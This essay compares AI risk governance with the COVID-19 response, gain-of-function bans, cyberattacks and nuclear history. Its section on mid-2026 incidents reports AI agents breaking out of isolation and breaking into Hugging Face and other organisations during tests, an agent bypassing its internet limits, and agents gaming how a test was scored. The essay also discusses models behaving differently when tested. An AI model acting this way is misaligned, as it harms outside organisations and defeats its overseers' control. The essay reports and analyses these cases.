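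His example was gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily, often to learn how it might evolve. A laboratory accident could start a pandemic. In early 2021, Soares had advised people to try to get this research banned as practice for AI. He thought a ban should be relatively easy to get, because only a few scientists did the work, governments paid for much of it and hardly anyone profited. COVID-19 had just killed millions of people and, whether or not it began in a laboratory, had shown what an escaped virus could do. By October 2022 there was still no ban. If governments could not manage this, he argued, nobody should expect them to restrain AI, where the profits are enormous and the danger is harder to explain.

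Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster, replied that COVID-19 was only one example. Governments can be competent at one thing and bad at an easier one, so he still put the chance of sensible action on AI at perhaps 10%. He suggested looking at the Y2K computer bug and the ban on biological weapons for better examples. Other readers mentioned the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which the United States acted quickly and forcefully, though not always wisely. Kaj Sotala recalled a finding by the philosopher Anders Sandberg that things are easy to ban as long as nobody really wants them. Chemical weapons had limited use in modern war, and industry found substitutes for the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Many people want AI, so Sandberg's finding suggests that it would be harder to restrict.

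A reader who had followed policy in Britain reported the opposite of Soares's experience, and concluded that governments were easy to influence and that too few people tried. Soares and his allies thought AI was a harder problem than any that governments had solved, so a decent performance on easier ones was not enough, which was a reasonable answer to such examples.

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher, and Shah both thought Soares was looking at the wrong institutions. They hoped a warning shot would change what AI companies did, whatever governments did. Thomas Larsen, another commenter, put the chance of a warning shot below 10%, but was about 80% confident that one would make people put more resources into safety and push capabilities less hard. He expected OpenAI to move most of its resources to safety research. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, offered to bet against him.

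Eli Lifland broke the hope into steps. He gave a 75% chance that there would be at least one warning shot, 50% that people worried about AI would have a good plan ready, 35% that they would have enough influence to carry it out, and 5% that the plan would then make the difference between disaster and a good future:

0.75 × 0.5 × 0.35 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0066

That is about 0.7%. Lifland called his numbers very rough but still thought 0.7% was high for a single way of reducing the danger. He estimated that a warning shot was fairly likely, but that the steps that had to follow it were, taken together, much less likely.

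### What governments did after COVID-19

Soares's example no longer holds as he stated it. In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against dangerous gain-of-function research, and in July 2026 the White House released a full policy. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, NIH director Bhattacharya (2026) calls it the first explicit prohibition on such work. Under the policy, the government will not fund research that seeks, or seriously risks, any of seven results and could also significantly harm society. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, lists the seven, which include making a pathogen spread more easily, making vaccines less effective against it, and recreating an extinct one. Researchers whose work might lead to such results must assess its risks and benefits, and an independent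 board then reviews it.

Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* explains that the government can withdraw funding from those who violate the policy and bar them from receiving more for up to five years. But the ban covers only federal support. Jones Day (2026), a law firm, quotes the policy's statement that only further legislation could stop all such research by American organisations, including privately funded work.

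The policy also may not make anyone safer. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter control of this research, thinks the policy could turn out either too lax or too strict, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). The immunologist Gigi Gronvall believes its purpose is to discourage all research on infectious disease. About half of the 40 projects the government suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and which doctors can treat, so suspending them seems a poor first step toward preventing another pandemic.

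So a government did respond to the warning, but in a way that neither Soares nor his critics had much reason to hope for. The order came more than five years after WHO called COVID-19 a pandemic. It followed a change of president, when many of the new president's supporters believed that the virus had come from a laboratory, which scientists still dispute. The critics had imagined experienced advisers slowly gaining influence, but it seems to have mattered more that the issue had become useful to one political party.

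The delay would matter even more with AI. The full policy came in July 2026, 76 months after March 2020. If the time horizon of AI models doubles every four months, it would double 19 times in that period. The US government could also restrict gain-of-function research by withholding funding, but it cannot restrict frontier AI developers this way because their money comes mostly from investors and customers.

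International reform has gone more slowly still. In May 2025 WHO's member states adopted a Pandemic Agreement, but they left out its hardest part, an annex on sharing pathogens and the products that companies make from them. Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline for the annex. In November WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gave a new target of May 2027. news.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* reports nine rounds of talks since July 2025 without agreement. Countries cannot sign or ratify the agreement until negotiators finish the annex, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*.

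The countries disagree because their interests conflict. Poorer countries are willing to share samples and genetic sequences quickly if they are assured of some of the vaccines. According to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*, richer countries want users to be able to download sequences anonymously, which would make it very hard to hold a company to its obligations. The main agreement would require participating manufacturers to give WHO access to 20% of their production in a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation. The world lost about a week in January 2020 to delays in sharing the genome, so the annex addresses a problem that arose during COVID-19.

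One binding reform, a set of amendments to the International Health Regulations, took effect in most countries in September 2025. The amendments created a new alert, the "pandemic emergency", above the one that WHO declared on 30 January 2020, so governments that wait for a higher alarm before acting will now have one. The United States rejected the amendments. Its withdrawal from WHO took effect on 22 January 2026, according to *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal*, an article from Rebel News, a Canadian outlet hostile to the agreement.

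Funding for preparation has mostly fallen short of what was promised. In 2022 President Biden asked Congress for $88.2 billion over five years to prepare for pandemics, and Congress did not approve it. In August 2025 the US health department began closing down 22 projects, worth almost $500 million, to develop mRNA vaccines, the kind that Moderna had made quickly in 2020.

Britain has done better, as the reader who disagreed with Soares might have predicted. It appointed a lead minister for biosecurity and an expert unit at the centre of government, according to the 2023–2025 edition of the UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy implementation report*. The next edition describes a new pandemic strategy backed by about £1 billion, a Moderna vaccine factory, and a "Biothreats Radar" that gives officials current data on outbreaks. These are the kind of general-purpose preparations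 that served Taiwan well. Britain ranked second in the world when its preparations were last scored, but that score measured them only on paper, and nobody will know how well the new measures work until the next outbreak.

### The AI incidents of July to September 2026

The summer of 2026 provided some evidence of how the world would respond to a warning shot from AI. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible.

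Anthropic then reviewed its own tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that three of Anthropic's models had broken into real organisations during badly configured evaluations, some as early as April. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent bypassed the limits on its internet access during training. OpenAI also revealed that agents had probed US government websites over the summer.

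METR thought the agents that attacked Hugging Face were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI described similar behaviour in 2016, in an AI system trained to play a boat-racing game. The boat went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race, because the training rewarded points. Shah had used this example in his exchange with Krakovna's readers to ask what counts as having already met a problem. In the Hugging Face attack, ten years later, the cause seems similar and the effects were far worse. This fits Shah's expectation that the causes of misalignment would not change much, but gives less support to his hope that developers would fix them while their systems were weak.

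Not everyone agrees that these events were warning shots. In a comment quoted under *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, the writer Gwern argues that calling something a warning shot is a conclusion, not an observation. Since nothing terrible happened, another person can call the same event a minor bug that engineers will soon fix. Jerry Kaplan reacted to the Hugging Face attack in roughly this way. COVID-19 cases in the next town were harder to explain away, because people there already had the disease everyone was being warned about.

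*Warning shots for AI existential risk* proposes that a society is more likely to respond to an event that comes early enough, makes a strong impression, happens suddenly and surprises people. The July attack was sudden and surprised many people. But it hurt nobody, and most of the public had never heard of Hugging Face, so it made a strong impression mainly on people who already followed AI. The increase in research speed at Anthropic was not sudden, because it built up over months.

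The responses came much faster than they had with gain-of-function research.

| Response | When (2026) | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks | August | None |
| Anthropic pauses its riskier training for several weeks | August | None |
| OpenAI pauses most training and testing of its strongest models with tools | September | None |
| OpenAI shelves the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | September | None |
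| Six companies sign an accord at the White House | September | None |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and a senator investigate | September | Could lead to penalties or laws, but sets no new rules |
| Bill to ban superintelligence enters Congress | September | None unless it passes |

OpenAI's pauses were real sacrifices. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the first, which covered training to get models ready for release. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. After the September incident, it promised to resume only once confident in additional safeguards. Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that GPT-6.1 Astra did not come out in October as planned because, in internal tests, it had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

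The companies acted within weeks, while governments had changed few binding rules by the end of the year, roughly as Hubinger and Shah had predicted. But there is little evidence so far for Larsen's stronger prediction that OpenAI would move most of its resources to safety. By early December OpenAI had released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, so the public waited about two months longer than planned and got a more capable system. OpenAI may well have fixed the fault in the meantime, but the company itself decided when the fix was good enough.

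Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord on 29 September. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) quotes Trump calling the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. It could still do some good, since an auditor who finds a problem creates a record that the company would have to explain later.

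It is less clear that the incidents prompted all the inquiries. An FTC official confirmed on 30 September that the agency was investigating the AI companies, but Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. Senator Josh Hawley's inquiry into OpenAI, however, was a direct response to the attack.

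The binding rules on American developers come mainly from the states and predate the summer's incidents. California's law had been in force since January 2026 when agents broke into other organisations' systems. New York also adopted its RAISE Act before July, although it is not yet in force. These laws are therefore no more a lesson from the summer than Taiwan's command centre, built after SARS, was a lesson from COVID-19. They should, however, give developers a deadline for reporting the next serious incident in either state.

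Five months is a short time to judge a government. Anyone who judged policy on gain-of-function research five months after COVID-19, or even after Soares's two and a half years, would have missed the ban. Pressure on Congress was still growing late in the year. Common Dreams, a progressive news site that favours regulation, reported that Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had warned that people could lose control of AI systems that improve themselves. The Berkeley statistician Will Fithian pointed out that Wang did not say Meta would slow down or that the government should require it to.

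Senator Bernie Sanders took the warning as a reason to pass the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which he and Representative Greg Casar had introduced in September. It would forbid anyone to develop systems far more intelligent than people, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist, and create a government department to oversee the technology. Sanders was counting on the new Democratic majority in Congress. But the bill would become law only if Trump, who opposes slowing AI down, signed it or Congress overrode his veto.

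Less sweeping laws would have a better chance, and the months after a near miss are a good time to write them. South Korea changed its law after the MERS outbreak, at a time when hardly anyone was ill, and this allowed it to approve a COVID-19 test in eight days.

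## How AI differs from a virus

The lessons South Korea learned from MERS helped it respond to COVID-19, partly because coronaviruses cause both diseases and laboratories can detect them with the same kind of test. AI has far less in common with either disease, but most of the differences between software and a virus don't affect what governments could learn from 2020.

### Likenesses and differences

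Richard Neustadt, who co-wrote the Harvard study of the swine flu programme, later worked with the historian Ernest May on a method for handling such comparisons. Their book *Thinking in Time* (1986) advises officials to list how a precedent resembles the present case and how it differs before relying on it. Swine flu is one of the book's examples. A list of differences from 1918 would have included antibiotics and the fact that nobody had found the virus outside one army base.

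A list of differences is useful once it is clear which lesson each difference affects. Antibiotics can treat the bacterial pneumonia that many victims of the 1918 flu had, so they were a good reason to doubt that swine flu would be as deadly, but not to doubt that it would spread. A difference weakens a lesson only if it breaks the chain of cause and effect behind that lesson, and it can also make a lesson stronger.

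### A product that people want

Nobody had to decide to spread COVID-19, whereas frontier AI exists because a few companies choose to build it, at great expense, in enormous data centres. Slowing the virus required governments to change how nearly everyone behaved, but to slow the training of the strongest models they would have to deal with perhaps a dozen companies. This makes early action more practical than it was in 2020, and it matters less whether the whole public becomes alarmed in time. The advantage lasts only while few organisations have such models, because once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable computers can run it.

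Concentration also removes a safeguard, because people can't protect themselves from AI as they could from the virus. In the spring of 2020, most Americans who stopped visiting businesses did so by choice, which slowed the virus even where officials were late. But someone who refuses to use a chatbot is just as exposed to an attack on the power grid as someone who uses one all day. Individuals can do little to make up for inaction by governments and companies, so the lesson that governments should act early applies even more strongly to AI.

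AI earns money and helps people, and the virus did neither. This is the usual explanation of why AI will be harder to restrain. It is correct but incomplete, because people in 2020 did want the things that spread the virus, such as travel, restaurants and open schools, and the arguments about lockdown were mostly about those. Vaccines eventually let people have them back at much lower risk. With AI, the useful ability and the dangerous one are often the same. A model that is good at finding flaws in software helps companies repair them and criminals exploit them. In the pandemic, people could accept severe restrictions as a temporary measure until science removed the need for them. It is harder to promise that restrictions on AI would be temporary.

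### Adaptation, immunity and remedies

The virus adapted to people's defences through mutation and selection, over months and without foresight, as variants that could infect vaccinated people outcompeted those that couldn't. A capable AI system may recognise a test and change its behaviour at once. This weakens the best of Heather Hallett's lessons, which was to try a mild measure early enough to find out whether it works. If a system behaves well after a company introduces a safeguard, it may be doing so only for the test. There is still good reason to test safeguards early, on systems too weak to deceive anyone, but what works on them may not work on their successors.

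Epidemics also subside as they run out of people to infect. Infection and vaccination gave people some immunity to COVID-19, and by 2023 most countries had lifted their restrictions, including countries that had handled 2020 badly. AI progress may level off, as growth usually does, but models would keep the abilities they already had. Governments may therefore find early mistakes with AI harder to recover from.

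The lack of an ending also raises a problem for people who want to slow AI down. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine in two days, and in 2020 every month's delay in infections brought a vaccine closer. People who avoided infection until 2021 were much less likely to die of it. Delaying AI is most valuable if something comparable to a vaccine will be ready when the delay ends. Safety researchers hope for reliable methods of controlling advanced systems, but nobody can say when they will have them.

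Another difference is that statisticians could count deaths from COVID-19. They argued about whether people had died of the virus or merely with it, and official counts missed about two-thirds of the excess deaths. But everyone agreed what a death was, and researchers could estimate excess deaths without settling each case. The harm from AI is much harder to isolate. Vanguard's *World at AI 'tipping point', UK PM warns* (2026) reports that Andy Burnham inferred from the speed and nature of the activity officials saw that AI had enabled the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. Even if he is right, nobody knows how much damage the same attackers would have done without AI. A government that promised to act once AI had caused a certain amount of harm might therefore never agree that the harm had reached that level. Triggers for action on AI have to rely mainly on what models can do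 and how they behave in tests.

The comparison with COVID-19 is weakest on remedies, because people in 2020 already knew how to slow a contagious disease. Officials could tell the public to stay two metres apart, and anyone could follow the instruction. The first of the four "guardrails" that Burnham wants countries to agree on is that "AI does what we want, and we can tell when it is going wrong" and intervene, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (2026). This is a goal, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee it for advanced systems. His other guardrails are more like instructions. Developers can report incidents quickly and let independent experts check their work, but these measures mostly help people to see a danger, as testing for the virus did.

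### Manheim's case against the biological comparison

David Manheim, who has worked on both pandemics and AI, argued in 2024 that comparing biological risk and AI risk misleads more than it helps. He accepted that people can use the comparison as an analytic tool and that similar strategies may sometimes work in both fields. But he found the differences much more compelling than the similarities, and he grouped them under three headings.

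The first difference is that AI could attack more kinds of targets than a pathogen can. A pathogen has to get into a body, and human bodies hardly change, have evolved defences and have been studied intensively. AI could do harm through bodies too, but also through computers, power grids, markets, courts and politics, few of which were built to withstand a capable attacker.

He next compared the efforts to reduce each danger. Health services, laboratory safety and an international ban on biological weapons were already in place against pandemics, while at most a few thousand people were working on the danger from AI, with perhaps tens of millions of dollars a year. He put health spending at tens of trillions of dollars a year. That is too high, since the world spends about $10 trillion, most of it on ordinary medical care, but the gap would be enormous on any plausible figures.

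On standards, Manheim pointed out that doctors know which diseases they must report and to whom, whereas no one had settled what counted as a reportable AI incident. He also noted that scientists who handle dangerous pathogens follow safety rules partly because they would be the first to fall ill, while AI researchers have no such personal reason to be careful.

Not all of these differences weaken the comparison, but the range of possible targets does. Distancing worked against every variant of the virus because each had to pass from person to person, whereas no single measure would block every way AI could do harm. General preparations, such as Taiwan's command centre, therefore offer more useful lessons for AI than particular measures such as distancing.

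The other two headings are mainly about how well prepared people were. If the world was much less prepared for AI than for a pandemic, the lesson that countries should prepare is more urgent, since countries with laboratories, treaties and reporting rules still did badly in 2020. Preparedness can also change. The European Union and California now require developers to report serious AI incidents, so part of Manheim's third argument is out of date.

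### Whether the pandemic was an easier problem

Some people draw a gloomier conclusion from the differences, arguing that if governments failed against a virus, a familiar kind of danger, they will surely fail against AI. Readers of Paul Christiano's 2022 post *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* argued about this at length. In the post, Christiano agreed with Eliezer Yudkowsky that there might be no fire alarm, and that even if everyone accepted the danger, there was a good chance the world would respond in a totally unproductive way.

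One reader agreed but thought there was also a decent chance of a somewhat productive response. The reader pointed out that government responses in early 2020 had ranged from very bad in the United States to good in Taiwan, and that Australia, Czechia, Vietnam, New Zealand and Iceland had also done mostly sensible things. The reader guessed that a good early response was one to two standard deviations better than the typical one, which on a bell curve would mean that between one country in six and one in 44 did that well.

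Another reader replied that experience of SARS might explain the good responses, in which case they offered little hope for AI, and listed five ways in which COVID-19 had been the easier problem:

- People can readily picture how a disease spreads and what might stop it.
- Humanity had been through earlier pandemics.
- Good masks and closed borders worked well and cost less than comparable measures against AI would.
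- The virus was not an agent and could not fight back intelligently.
- AI seems to raise all the divisive questions that the pandemic did, and adds others, such as who should control AI and whether AI systems have rights.

The first reader disputed the item about intuition, saying that people had understood roughly how one person infects another but were often badly confused about exponential growth. The reader had helped make an educational game about it, and some policymakers reported that the game finally made them understand, a year into the pandemic. The reader also thought that SARS was only one of several things a good response depended on. Others were whether someone who understood the problem was advising the leaders when they panicked, how advanced a country's technology was, and whether its government could carry out many plans at once. Good advice and technology might be more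 available for AI than they had been for COVID-19.

The argument from Taiwan has a weakness that neither reader mentioned. Taiwan and New Zealand kept their people safe by controlling their borders, without needing other countries to respond well. A small country with an excellent AI policy would still be exposed to systems that companies build in California or Beijing. With AI, whether the United States and China respond well matters much more than how many governments do. The first reader observed that governments facing a new crisis mostly copy one another, which could help a small country's policy to spread, but the United States would have to be one of the countries that copied it.

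COVID-19 killed people and ruined businesses, but it never threatened the survival of governments, and some grew more powerful. Some AI disasters would threaten governments themselves, which might make them respond faster.

Burnham's behaviour fits this suggestion. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (2026) cites the Financial Times' view that AI seemed largely peripheral for him when he took office in July. After the attack on a government department and the AI Security Institute's letter, he promised to take personal charge of the country's defence against AI risks. One prime minister's behaviour is weak evidence, and the letter arrived two days after the department announced the disruption, so the effects of the attack and the letter are hard to separate. A commentator The Week quotes thought it reflected poorly on Burnham that he had taken so long.

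The readers then disagreed about whether Australia's response to COVID-19 had succeeded. By mid-2022 the disease had killed about 0.37 of every 1,000 Australians, compared with 3 of every 1,000 Americans. Some thought these figures proved that it had. Others answered that Australia had kept its restrictions regardless of the drawbacks, and had been right in 2020 only by luck. The readers disagreed about whether precautions had been worthwhile even though they had death counts, which they would not have when judging precautions against AI.

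### The pace of adoption

A virus spreads without anyone deciding to adopt it, whereas a hospital or law firm has to decide to use AI and then reorganise its work. This process of adoption is central to *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the slower work of turning those methods into products, and the adoption of the products by people and organisations. They think AI changes society only as fast as it is adopted, which will probably take decades.

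Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is electricity. Factories took about 40 years to gain much from electric motors. Owners who replaced a steam engine with one large motor saved little. The gains came when they put small motors on separate machines, rearranged the factory and retrained the staff. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against measuring adoption by the number of users. In August 2024 about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but so lightly that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

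More recent figures support the view that businesses are adopting AI more slowly than its capabilities are growing. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share of American firms using AI had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on responses to the same Census Bureau survey question. That is an increase of about a fifth, over a period in which the time horizon of AI models would quadruple if it doubled every four months. Large companies are moving faster. The consultancy McKinsey found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

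COVID-19's lesson about urgency applies less to harms that come through ordinary use of AI, such as lost jobs, because adoption is slow. A government has years to watch how AI affects accountants, and it can change course if its first policies turn out badly. John Coogan made a similar objection to Matt Shumer's essay when he predicted bottlenecks in one sector after another.

Slow adoption offers much less protection against dangers that arise inside AI companies. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking part in a test, and no customer had adopted them. AI could also start to speed up research at Anthropic without any other firm using it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people give a system important responsibilities only after it has proved itself in less important ones, so a system that misinterprets its instructions would fail long before it had much power. This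 is true of ordinary business, but nobody gave the July agents responsibility for Hugging Face's systems, and they got in anyway. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how much a system can do without anyone's consent, which adoption figures don't measure.

Criminals are also likely to adopt AI faster than firms, because they don't need approval from a regulator or a legal department. ITPro reports that the British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) heard of more AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. Some of the increase may reflect better detection and reporting. But if most of it is real, attackers went from using AI rarely to using it often in less time than many companies take to approve a new supplier.

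### Cyberattacks and contagion

Computer attacks are the one area where an AI danger could spread almost literally by contagion. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. Manheim had heard that computer security specialists often dislike the comparison with biological viruses, and the speed of worms is one good reason. In January 2003, the number of computers infected by the Slammer worm at first doubled every 8.5 seconds. It grew as much in one minute as COVID-19 did in three weeks, and within ten minutes the worm had reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines.

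A government cannot respond a week sooner to an outbreak that is over in ten minutes, so any useful action against a fast worm has to come before it starts. Microsoft had published a fix for the flaw six months before this outbreak, and computers that had it were immune.

Shostack and Dykstra (2024), in *Handling Pandemic-Scale Cyber Threats*, asked what American officials should learn from COVID-19 about computer attacks. They defined a pandemic-scale cyber event mainly as one that would force every member of a large group to change how they live or work for a month or more, and found that none had yet occurred. The faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in July 2024 disrupted, by one estimate, 674,000 organisations, but most people only had to follow a set of steps once. A flaw that permanently damaged the large routers at the core of the internet might qualify, since manufacturers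 make only a handful a day and could not quickly replace thousands.

They drew six lessons from a book by the Covid Crisis Group, a panel of American experts.

| Trouble during the pandemic | What it suggests for a very large cyberattack |
|---|---|
| Health data came in late, some of it by fax | Set up a body to collect statistics on attacks beforehand |
| Informal contacts between doctors and scientists were often more useful than official channels | Help security experts to share information, perhaps even when they have signed confidentiality agreements |
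| Many agencies had a role and none clearly led | Agree in advance who has the authority to do what |
| Confusing messages cost officials the public's trust | Prepare clear messages, and ways to send them if the internet fails |
| Plans existed but did not explain what to do | Write specific instructions and rehearse them |
| Existing social problems made the harm worse | Plan for people who cannot repair their own devices |

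None of these lessons depends on contagion. Each would apply to any sudden disruption that affects a whole country, including a solar storm, which Shostack and Dykstra also consider. Their advice would therefore still hold if an attack had not spread from machine to machine. They also note where the metaphor fails. Large software companies already distribute fixes routinely, and victims can often restore what they have lost. When attackers wiped 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco, for example, staff could reinstall them. But the world had about three months of warning as COVID-19 emerged, and it might get none before a major attack.

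The British warnings of late 2026 were about attacks of this general kind. In a report published on 3 November, the NCSC judged it "highly likely" that criminals or others would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure by 2028. In such an attack, intruders lock an organisation's files and demand payment. The prediction sounded more certain by the time it reached the public, as in ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026). Also on 3 November, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called a serious breach "extremely likely" and said that public bodies and companies were not ready, as Stan (2026) reported in *UK AI minister says a serious cyber breach is 'extremely likely'*. The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions came just over three weeks later.

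Eastern Eye's *AI cyberattacks could cripple UK's hospitals, power stations by 2028* describes a computer intrusion that caused physical damage. In October, hackers took control of refrigeration at French supermarkets and raised the temperature in some units above 50°C, so the shops had to throw food away. Similar attacks followed in several other European countries in November.

These events were serious, but the public evidence suggests they were not contagious. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) summarises what the NCSC had learned about the attacks since September. Attackers were connecting AI models to ordinary hacking tools, which let the models plan an intrusion, check the results and try again. They exploited old weaknesses, and AI made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent but gave them no ability that ordinary attackers lacked. One group can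 attack thousands of organisations this way without any victim infecting another. The number of attacks therefore depends on how many attackers there are and how much computing they can afford, rather than on a reproduction number, and herd immunity won't reduce it.

The attack on the department was also not pandemic-scale by Shostack and Dykstra's definition. Benefit and pension payments continued, although people had trouble keeping appointments and updating their details. The Savage Minds essay says the likeness to COVID-19 is now hard to miss, but it calls the "digital pandemic" a series of localised events. It traces such warnings back at least to 2020, when Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum, said that a comprehensive cyberattack would make COVID-19 look minor. It also complains that companies that warn of catastrophe often sell the protection. That is a reason to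 check their claims, though the NCSC is a public agency and does not sell protection.

The lesson about acting early applies better to these attacks than to advanced AI in general, because people already know how to defend against them. Installing fixes, keeping backups and replacing old equipment all work, and most organisations could have done more of this years ago. Richard Horne, who runs the NCSC, blamed decades of "tech on the cheap", a phrase also used in the NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026). Unlike the coronavirus, which doctors could not use to treat patients, AI can also help defenders find weaknesses before attackers do.

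Britain had already done some of this work. Burnham told MPs that the department had followed a "well-rehearsed plan". A bill before Parliament would also improve the statistics by making operators of essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours. Later that week Narayan advised people to open a second bank account in case an attack disabled their usual bank. Like a month's supply of dry food in February 2020, a spare account costs little and does no harm if it is never needed.

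## Other shocks used as comparisons

People who think the pandemic is a poor analogy for AI usually propose another comparison. AI governance researchers often choose nuclear weapons, while others prefer the Year 2000 computer problem, the 2008 financial crisis, or the spread of electricity and factory machines. These shocks unfolded at very different speeds, from the atomic bomb, which changed warfare in one morning, to electricity, which took decades to change factories.

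### How often technology jumps

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) is an attempt to find out how often technology moves in sudden jumps. By April 2020 Katja Grace and her colleagues at this research group had collected 38 trends, such as the speed of crossing the Atlantic and the height of the tallest building. They measured each jump by how many years early it came. For a trend that rises steadily,

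size of jump = (new record − old record) ÷ yearly progress − years between the records

Suppose a record stands at 600 and has been rising by 2 a year, and five years later someone reaches 800. At the old rate, that rise would have taken 100 years instead of five, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts ignored jumps of less than ten years and called those of at least a hundred years "large".

For an exponential trend, the same method uses doublings. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful, which is two doublings. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful, which is eleven more doublings. At the earlier rate, those would have taken about 5,500 years. AI Impacts' own calculation gives about 7,000.

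AI Impacts counted 88 sudden jumps equal to ten or more years of progress, 39 of them large. Many came from patchy records, so an apparent jump may only be a gap in the data. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) lists just ten events that clearly brought more than a century of progress at once, including the first great Egyptian pyramid, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables and the first intercontinental missile.

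The researchers picked trends they thought likely to contain jumps, so they could not estimate how often an ordinary technology jumps. About a third of their trends had a large, clear jump, and the share among technologies in general is probably lower. They found no jump from some famous inventions. Deaths from syphilis, for example, did not fall abruptly when penicillin arrived. The two AI trends in the sample, chess and image recognition, were also smooth.

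The results also depend on which curve the researchers assumed for a trend. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of trend if ship weight had been growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if growth had been faster than exponential and heading towards a vertical line, as the naval records suggest. The ship was also a commercial failure, so a large jump need not matter much.

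The most useful example for AI is the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for sixteen years, but none could fly far enough to cross. The first that could crossed about four times as fast as the best passenger ship. People could have foreseen this jump by tracking the speed and range of aeroplanes, but not by tracking only the record for crossings. AI may produce surprises in the same way. An agent that can manage nine of the ten steps in a cyberattack may do little damage, while a slightly better one may complete the attack.

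The study is less reassuring about AI than its short list of events suggests, because AI Impacts measured jumps by how many years early they came. If the time horizon of AI models doubles every four months, a model with ten times the expected horizon is only about 13 months early. AI Impacts would not count it, though it could easily catch a government unprepared. To be ten years early, a model would need a horizon about a billion times longer than expected. COVID-19 infections did not jump in this sense either, since they grew by fairly regular doublings.

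Grace also noticed that jumps often come with a lasting change in a trend's growth rate. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in growth rate, and in fourteen of those a change coincided with a jump. She called this a quick observation that needed checking. If the pattern holds, a sudden advance in AI would be a reason to expect more fast progress afterwards.

### Nuclear weapons

Physicists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and within months a few of them saw that it might lead to a bomb. Leo Szilard tried to persuade his colleagues to keep their results secret and helped alert President Roosevelt. The public learned of the danger on 6 August 1945, when the United States destroyed Hiroshima.

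For a few years after the atomic bombings of 1945, governments seriously discussed proposals that would normally have seemed absurd. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled the raw materials and held a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, which it saw as a way to preserve the American lead, and tested its own bomb in 1949. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons took effect only in 1970, by which time five countries had the bomb.

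This is a discouraging precedent for people who hope that one shocking incident will quickly lead to a treaty on AI. The nuclear treaty did eventually have some success, though. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, while President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 might have them in the 1970s.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history. Many support controlling materials. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to make. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make, so governments could track chips much as inspectors track uranium. Girish Sastry and colleagues favour this approach but acknowledge that the comparison has limits. Chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and releasing a model's weights has no direct nuclear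 parallel.

Proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency attract similar objections. Critics say that the agency has had trouble enforcing its rules, that software changes quickly and is hard to inspect, and that governments do not agree about the danger of AI the way they did about the bomb after Hiroshima. Mauricio Baker, who studied how countries verified nuclear agreements, is more hopeful. He thinks AI agreements might be no harder to verify if inspectors concentrate on chips and engineers develop the methods beforehand.

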